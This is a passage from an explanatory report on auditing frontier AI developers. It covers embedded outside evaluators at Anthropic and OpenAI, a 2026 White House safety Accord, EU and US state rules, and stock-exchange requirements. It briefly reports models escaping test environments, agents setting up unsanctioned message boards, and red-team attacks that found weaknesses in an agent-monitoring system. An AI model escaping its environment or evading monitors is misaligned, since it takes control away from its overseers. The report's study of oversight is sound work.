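In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks the evaluators are good choices, but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. OpenAI describes this as a first phase and plans a longer project with Transluce in early 2027, so access may improve.

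Employees also need to feel free to talk to the evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this, but colleagues who believe Balesni and Korbak may say less to Apollo or METR. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

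Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that banks get whole teams of rotating examiners with decades of established practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell has no inside knowledge of the project, but repeating even two audits for each of Anthropic's releases would take nearly nine full-time people.

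### Where external audits are weak

Many outside auditors depend on the company they audit for their next contract. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes how this could go wrong when a firm helps design a developer's safety controls, agrees to audit only some of them, and issues a favourable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's company sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules, but her example does not depend on that.

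Evaluators can avoid this by raising money elsewhere. METR's *Updates* mention commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, and Anthropic has discussed trials with other nonprofits that would cover their own costs. But an evaluator that takes no fee still depends on the developer for future access. Embedded outsiders may also grow friendly with the engineers after months in the same office, as internal auditors do.

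Limited access is a separate weakness, and it may persist even when both sides act in good faith. For example, METR received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees, so it could not tell how much pressure they had felt. Giving auditors more access also creates more places from which secrets can leak. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

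There are also few qualified evaluators, and METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. It can compare the two companies, but the outside checks at both could now miss the kinds of fault that METR tends to overlook. One proposal in the talks that Reuters described would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make the shortage worse. Small teams can still be useful. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI.

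Outside reviews can be slow, too. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

Finally, auditors have no agreed standard to apply. Desai criticizes the White House Accord for not defining who qualifies as an independent assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The science of testing is also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings. An independent auditor can't remove that uncertainty, but it has less reason than the developer to hide it.

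### Why outsiders need internal auditors

Outside auditors do better work when someone inside has kept good records, because they can't review logs that nobody kept before they arrived. After its 2025 review, METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers, because this would make claims of having found nothing worrying more convincing.

Good records also let a small outside team check a lot of work. Suppose internal auditors have documented 200 tests, 20 of them unsound. An outsider who repeats 20 tests chosen at random has about an 89% chance of picking at least one unsound test, and can then look for others like it.

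Someone also has to follow up after the outside auditors leave. In early 2026, METR recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all of its employees' use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, up from 10%. An internal auditor could check the coverage every month and tell the board if it had stopped rising.

This is a good argument for having both kinds of auditor. But outsiders who rely on internal auditors' records inherit any omissions, so both are more likely to miss the same problems. Outside auditors should draw some samples from the raw data themselves and run some tests that the in-house team did not design. The company should not choose any specialists they bring in, although it would in a co-sourced audit.

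### When internal audit is not enough

Internal audit can be enough when a failure would mainly hurt the company. If a faulty scheduling program wastes a developer's computing time, the directors want to know about it, they can order a repair, and they don't have to convince anyone else that the repair worked. Internal audit is not enough when any of these three conditions is missing.

The most important case is harm to people outside the company. A developer whose model helps someone start an epidemic would suffer only a small part of the harm, so even an honest board may accept more risk than the public would. Liability can narrow this gap by making the company compensate victims, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. In the industries that Stein and colleagues studied, public bodies are more involved in audits when a failure could badly hurt third parties, the risk is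 uncertain, the company's claims are expensive to verify and the information is sensitive. For example, government inspectors take part in every step of certifying an aircraft, while private auditors do most of the work on radio devices.

Stein and colleagues would let a company choose the firm that audits it only when the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. Because neither is true of frontier models yet, they want public bodies to take part directly in the most sensitive model tests. They would leave most governance and security audits to private firms under public oversight. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this.

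A good internal audit can be useless if the board shares management's interests. Suppose a developer will sell shares to the public in three weeks. Its auditors report that the evaluators gave a new model too few attempts at the dangerous tasks, and that repeating the tests will take a month. Every director owns shares and votes to launch the model anyway. An outside firm that reported only to the same directors would not have helped. The auditor needs to report to someone who does not gain from the launch, such as a regulator.

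Companies also sometimes have to convince people who have no reason to trust them. Suppose two developers agree not to train a more powerful model until both have better safeguards, and the first developer's internal auditors certify that it has kept the agreement. They may be right, but the second developer can't tell whether they are bluffing, and may start training in case they are. An outside auditor whom both accept could inspect each company's computing records and tell the other only whether that company complied. The first developer's customers might accept weaker evidence, because they can at least test the product themselves.

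An internal audit whose findings stay secret may lead to a repair, but it cannot help people outside the company protect themselves. An internal auditor who found that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors' chats could have had them switched on. But a government that wanted to know whether anyone had misused the models would have had to wait for Anthropic's disclosure, which came months after the gap closed. An external audit has the same limitation if the contract forbids publication. Transluce, for example, may find a serious fault in OpenAI's tests of an internal model and be unable to tell the public.

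Even a published finding may change nothing if nobody can compel the company to act. Equifax's internal auditors found its patching problem two years before the breach, and an outside auditor would have had no more power to order the repair. METR's 2025 review left three significant objections unresolved, and Anthropic was free to disagree with all of them. Stein and colleagues recommend that developers commit in advance to how they will respond to particular audit results. A developer could promise, for instance, to delay any model whose dangerous-capability tests an auditor judges too weak. But unless a contract or law makes the promise binding, the developer can drop it when the delay becomes expensive.

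## What laws and voluntary agreements require

In September 2026, six AI companies promised that employees and outsiders would check their safety controls, but the promise has no legal force. The binding laws on frontier AI in the European Union and several US states leave most decisions about internal auditing to the developer.

### The White House Accord, layer by layer

President Trump and senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI) on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments. The Accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures, and each of its four layers is a single sentence.

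The first layer is internal controls, which require each company to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. According to the text in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, this covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models do not hack into systems. Because the commitment includes training, it would apply to activity like the message boards that OpenAI's agents set up in May 2026. But the Accord does not list the controls a company needs or limit how often they may fail.

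The second layer is an internal team that the company must "empower" to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.

In the third layer, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the same controls work as intended. As Desai complained, the Accord does not define the auditor's independence. It also contains no testing methods and does not require companies to publish the results, as the National Law Review points out. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, argues for such rules, partly because careless auditors could otherwise undercut careful ones. Established auditors would benefit from these rules, but the concern is reasonable because a company in a hurry can choose the least demanding auditor if any firm qualifies.

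The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board. It receives reports from the auditors and the people who run the controls, and must ensure that the company fixes what they find. The National Law Review considers this potentially significant, because directors would hear about unresolved risks in a model that managers have a financial reason to launch. But the Accord does not define an independent committee or specify what it should do about a serious finding. A founder who controls the company could perhaps still choose the committee's members.

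### Whether the internal team is an internal audit function

A company could satisfy the Accord with an internal audit function or with a much weaker team. The sentence on the internal team does not cover who appoints the team's head, who sets its budget, what records it may see, or whether it is separate from senior management.

The only reporting line mentioned is to the board committee, which must receive reports from "the internal and external auditors and evaluators". If the internal team counts as the internal auditors, its reports reach the directors. However, the committee also receives reports from the engineers who operate the controls, so reporting to it does not make a team independent. The head of research could still decide the internal team's pay and promotions.

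The team's task is also narrower than an internal auditor's. Suppose a developer designs a filter to stop 90% of requests for help with biological weapons, and it does. The team could truthfully report that the filter is working as intended, even if one dangerous request in ten is far too many to let through. An internal audit function would also judge whether the filter was adequate. The Accord uses the same phrase, "working as intended", for the external auditor, who could also fail to consider whether the filter was adequate.

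The Accord is stronger on repairs than some earlier schemes. Unlike the SMACTR procedure, it makes both the internal team and the board committee responsible for making sure repairs happen.

But a duty to "ensure" repairs could mean that the team retests the filter after the engineers have changed it and tells the committee if it still fails, which is ordinary audit work. It could also mean that the team has to make the repair happen, which requires authority over engineers and choosing between possible fixes. The team would then be making management decisions and later judging a filter it had helped to repair. A company could avoid this conflict by making the engineers responsible for repairs and limiting the internal team to checking and reporting.

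On a plain reading, an ordinary safety team could serve as the second layer. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose criticism reaches the board, might need few changes to qualify, even though it belongs to the second line of the Three Lines Model.

### The deadlines set in December

The Accord set no dates. The administration's AI task force adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of the signatories, and SpaceX attended as the owner of xAI. The White House announced dates afterwards, which CNA (2026) lists.

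| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that monitor models' alignment and stop them from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Will aim" to have the independent board committee meet and review compliance with the Accord |

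The wording on the board meeting is weaker than the rest. If a company forms its team in December but its directors never meet, it would have missed only a target.

The order of the dates is also awkward, because auditors need criteria and the companies have promised to have auditors in place a month before the minimum standards. In January, the internal team could list the existing controls and test them against the company's own safety framework, but not yet against the new standards. If the board committee meets on the last possible day, it may have the standards but no audit based on them.

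The December statement also describes the work differently from the Accord, referring to an internal team and an external auditor who will "monitor model safety". Monitoring models is usually a safety team's job, so a company could follow the statement by hiring more people to do it and still have nobody assigned to check that team's work.

A smaller problem is that the word "hire" could seem to exclude an evaluator that takes no fee, such as METR in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A sensible reading would include such an evaluator, but the Accord's own word, "partner", fits better.

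### What the companies have announced

Anthropic had begun arranging outside evaluation before it signed the Accord. On 18 September, it announced an agreement with the consultancy Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up embedded evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

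A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cited the Accord when it announced METR's access. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the policy also says they should not depend on the company financially or operationally. This policy is more specific than anything in the Accord, but it is unclear whether Accenture meets it, given its business ties to Anthropic. Anthropic also said it was in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluation.

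METR's team embedded at Anthropic works separately from the rest of METR. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team is doing. This limits leaks, but it also means the team cannot freely ask its colleagues for help.

OpenAI presented the four assessments it announced on 16 November as support for its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. Mowshowitz thinks the assessments plausibly satisfy the Accord but finds them more restrictive than the access Sam Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes them as more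 restrictive than what Altman had promised.

The work fits the Accord's third layer to different degrees. Apollo Research and METR will examine fairly directly whether OpenAI's controls work. Goodfire's project is closer to engineering support than to an audit, though it may well make the models safer.

The rules on employees' statements could also limit what Apollo publishes. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a month. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from mistaken or malicious claims, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish a claim when an employee's word is the only evidence.

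All of these announcements concern outside evaluators. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also took part in the December meeting, and the same dates apply to them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called the Accord "a start" when he signed it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### What happens if a company breaks the Accord

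Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it includes no penalties, no government certification and no federal agency to supervise it. The task force can ask companies about their deadlines, but the Accord gives it no power to punish a company that misses one.

A company that falsely claimed to have carried out the Accord could still get into legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices and could in principle treat such a claim as deception. Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out when he named agencies that could deal with bad actors. But Tom's Guide reports that the FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers.

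Companies may also be sued over what their models do. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, brought under California's computer fraud law. California also sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Such lawsuits give directors a reason to want honest auditors, but they usually begin after someone has been harmed.

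*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's dismissals of employees in October show the risks of self-policing, though the reasons for the dismissals are still disputed. None of the Accord's four layers protects an employee who tells an auditor about a fault.

The National Law Review partly defends the Accord, arguing that a rule requiring companies to have working controls and independent tests could remain useful for longer than a detailed technical rule, because models change quickly. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, so this may not happen soon.

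### The European Union's Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

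Commitment 8 of that chapter requires each signatory to assign four kinds of responsibility within the company for "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. Directors or another independent body oversee risk management, executives are responsible for managing the risks, other senior staff support and monitor the work, and someone provides assurance that it is adequate. This assurance goes to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body, and must include internal assurance and, "as appropriate", external assurance.

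This is closer to internal auditing than the Accord is. It covers whether the company's methods are adequate, so an auditor who found that the 90% filter worked as designed would still have to ask whether 90% was enough. The Code also separates risk monitoring from the business. One way to comply is to put monitoring under an executive who does not also run research or product development.

However, the Code does not strictly require an internal audit function. A company counts as meeting the assurance requirement if it makes someone such as a chief audit executive responsible for assurance, supported by an internal audit function or an equivalent. It may choose another arrangement if it can justify the choice. Smaller companies can instead have the board periodically assess how the company manages its risks.

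A signatory also decides how many auditors it needs, how often they work and what they examine first. Commitment 8 does not prevent the chief executive from dismissing the chief audit executive, and the company does not have to publish the audit reports. The Code does require signatories to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor could cite that requirement if the head of research refused them time on the company's chips.

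The Commission can enforce the AI Act, which requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model on its own or with independent experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Commission cannot fine a company simply for breaking a promise in a voluntary code.

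The European Commission could cite a weak audit team as evidence against a developer, but it would still have to show that the developer breached the EU AI Act. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the Act still applies to it, and it has to show by other means that it complies.

### US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on developers' own safety frameworks. It applies most fully to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the company uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and which internal governance practices ensure that employees carry out the framework.

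The company can decide what those practices are, such as an internal audit function, a committee of executives or a yearly check by the safety team. But once it has published a description of them, the law requires it to follow them. If a developer's framework promises that internal auditors will review every release and they skip one, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Developers may respond by promising less. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether the company complies with its framework, which gives directors a reason to have internal auditors check compliance.

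Unlike the Accord, SB 53 requires a protected reporting channel for employees. Large developers must let certain employees who work on catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously, and must update them on the investigation every month. Developers must also tell officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter, though they need not tell anyone a report accuses. An internal audit team could run this channel, as Schuett suggested, but the law does not require this.

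New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach, requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with billions in revenue may worry more about the embarrassment of a public case than about the fine.

Illinois SB 315 goes further than either of these by providing for annual independent audits from 2028. The audits could add an outsider's judgement to the developer's own account. They would also give developers a practical reason to employ internal auditors, who could find gaps and organise the evidence before the outside auditors arrived.

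Two California bills from 2025 deal with the auditors themselves. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. The register would partly fill a gap in the Accord, which lets any firm call itself an auditor. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, would let the attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI models. Developers would have a strong incentive to seek certification, because they could use it as a defence if someone sued over an injury or damage to property. But if developers can choose among certifiers, they may go to the most lenient one, and people harmed by a model that should not have been certified would find it harder to win compensation.

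### Stock-exchange rules

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires most of the companies it lists to have an internal audit function that gives management and the board's audit committee continuing assessments of the company's risk management and internal controls. A company may outsource this function, but not to the firm that audits its accounts. Newly listed companies have a year to set it up. The audit committee must also meet regularly with the internal auditors, separately from management.

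Nasdaq has no such rule. It proposed one in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia list their shares on Nasdaq, so their exchange does not require them to have internal auditors, though they can choose to. A developer preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was in the autumn of 2026, would need internal auditors if it listed on the NYSE.

Even where an internal audit function is compulsory, it need not examine AI safety. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. Internal auditors often spend much of their time on this work, such as checking whether the company recorded revenue from a customer's subscription in the right quarter. A model's ability to help someone make a poison does not affect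 the accuracy of the accounts, so a company could have flawless financial controls and very weak safety tests.

The NYSE's phrase "risk management" is broad enough to include dangerous capabilities, but the exchange lets each company set its own audit plan. Audit committee members must understand finance but don't have to know anything about AI. The committee can still add safety evaluations to the plan. The auditors doing this work would have an established reporting line, but the committee would probably have to hire people who could judge the tests.

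The table compares five of these sources of obligations.

| Source | Binding? | Internal team required? | Independence defined? | Audit report public? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Yes, but it need not be an internal audit function | No | No duty to publish | None |
| EU Code, Commitment 8 | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding | Internal assurance, for which an internal audit function is one option | Only in part: assurance goes to the board or another independent body | No duty to publish | None under the Code; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the Act |
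| California SB 53 | Yes | No, but the developer must describe its internal governance | No | No, but the safety framework is public | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | No; similar to California | No | No, but the safety framework is public | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| NYSE listing rules | Yes, for most companies listed there | Yes, an internal audit function, which can be outsourced | For members of the audit committee, but not for the internal auditors | No | Public reprimand, suspension or delisting |
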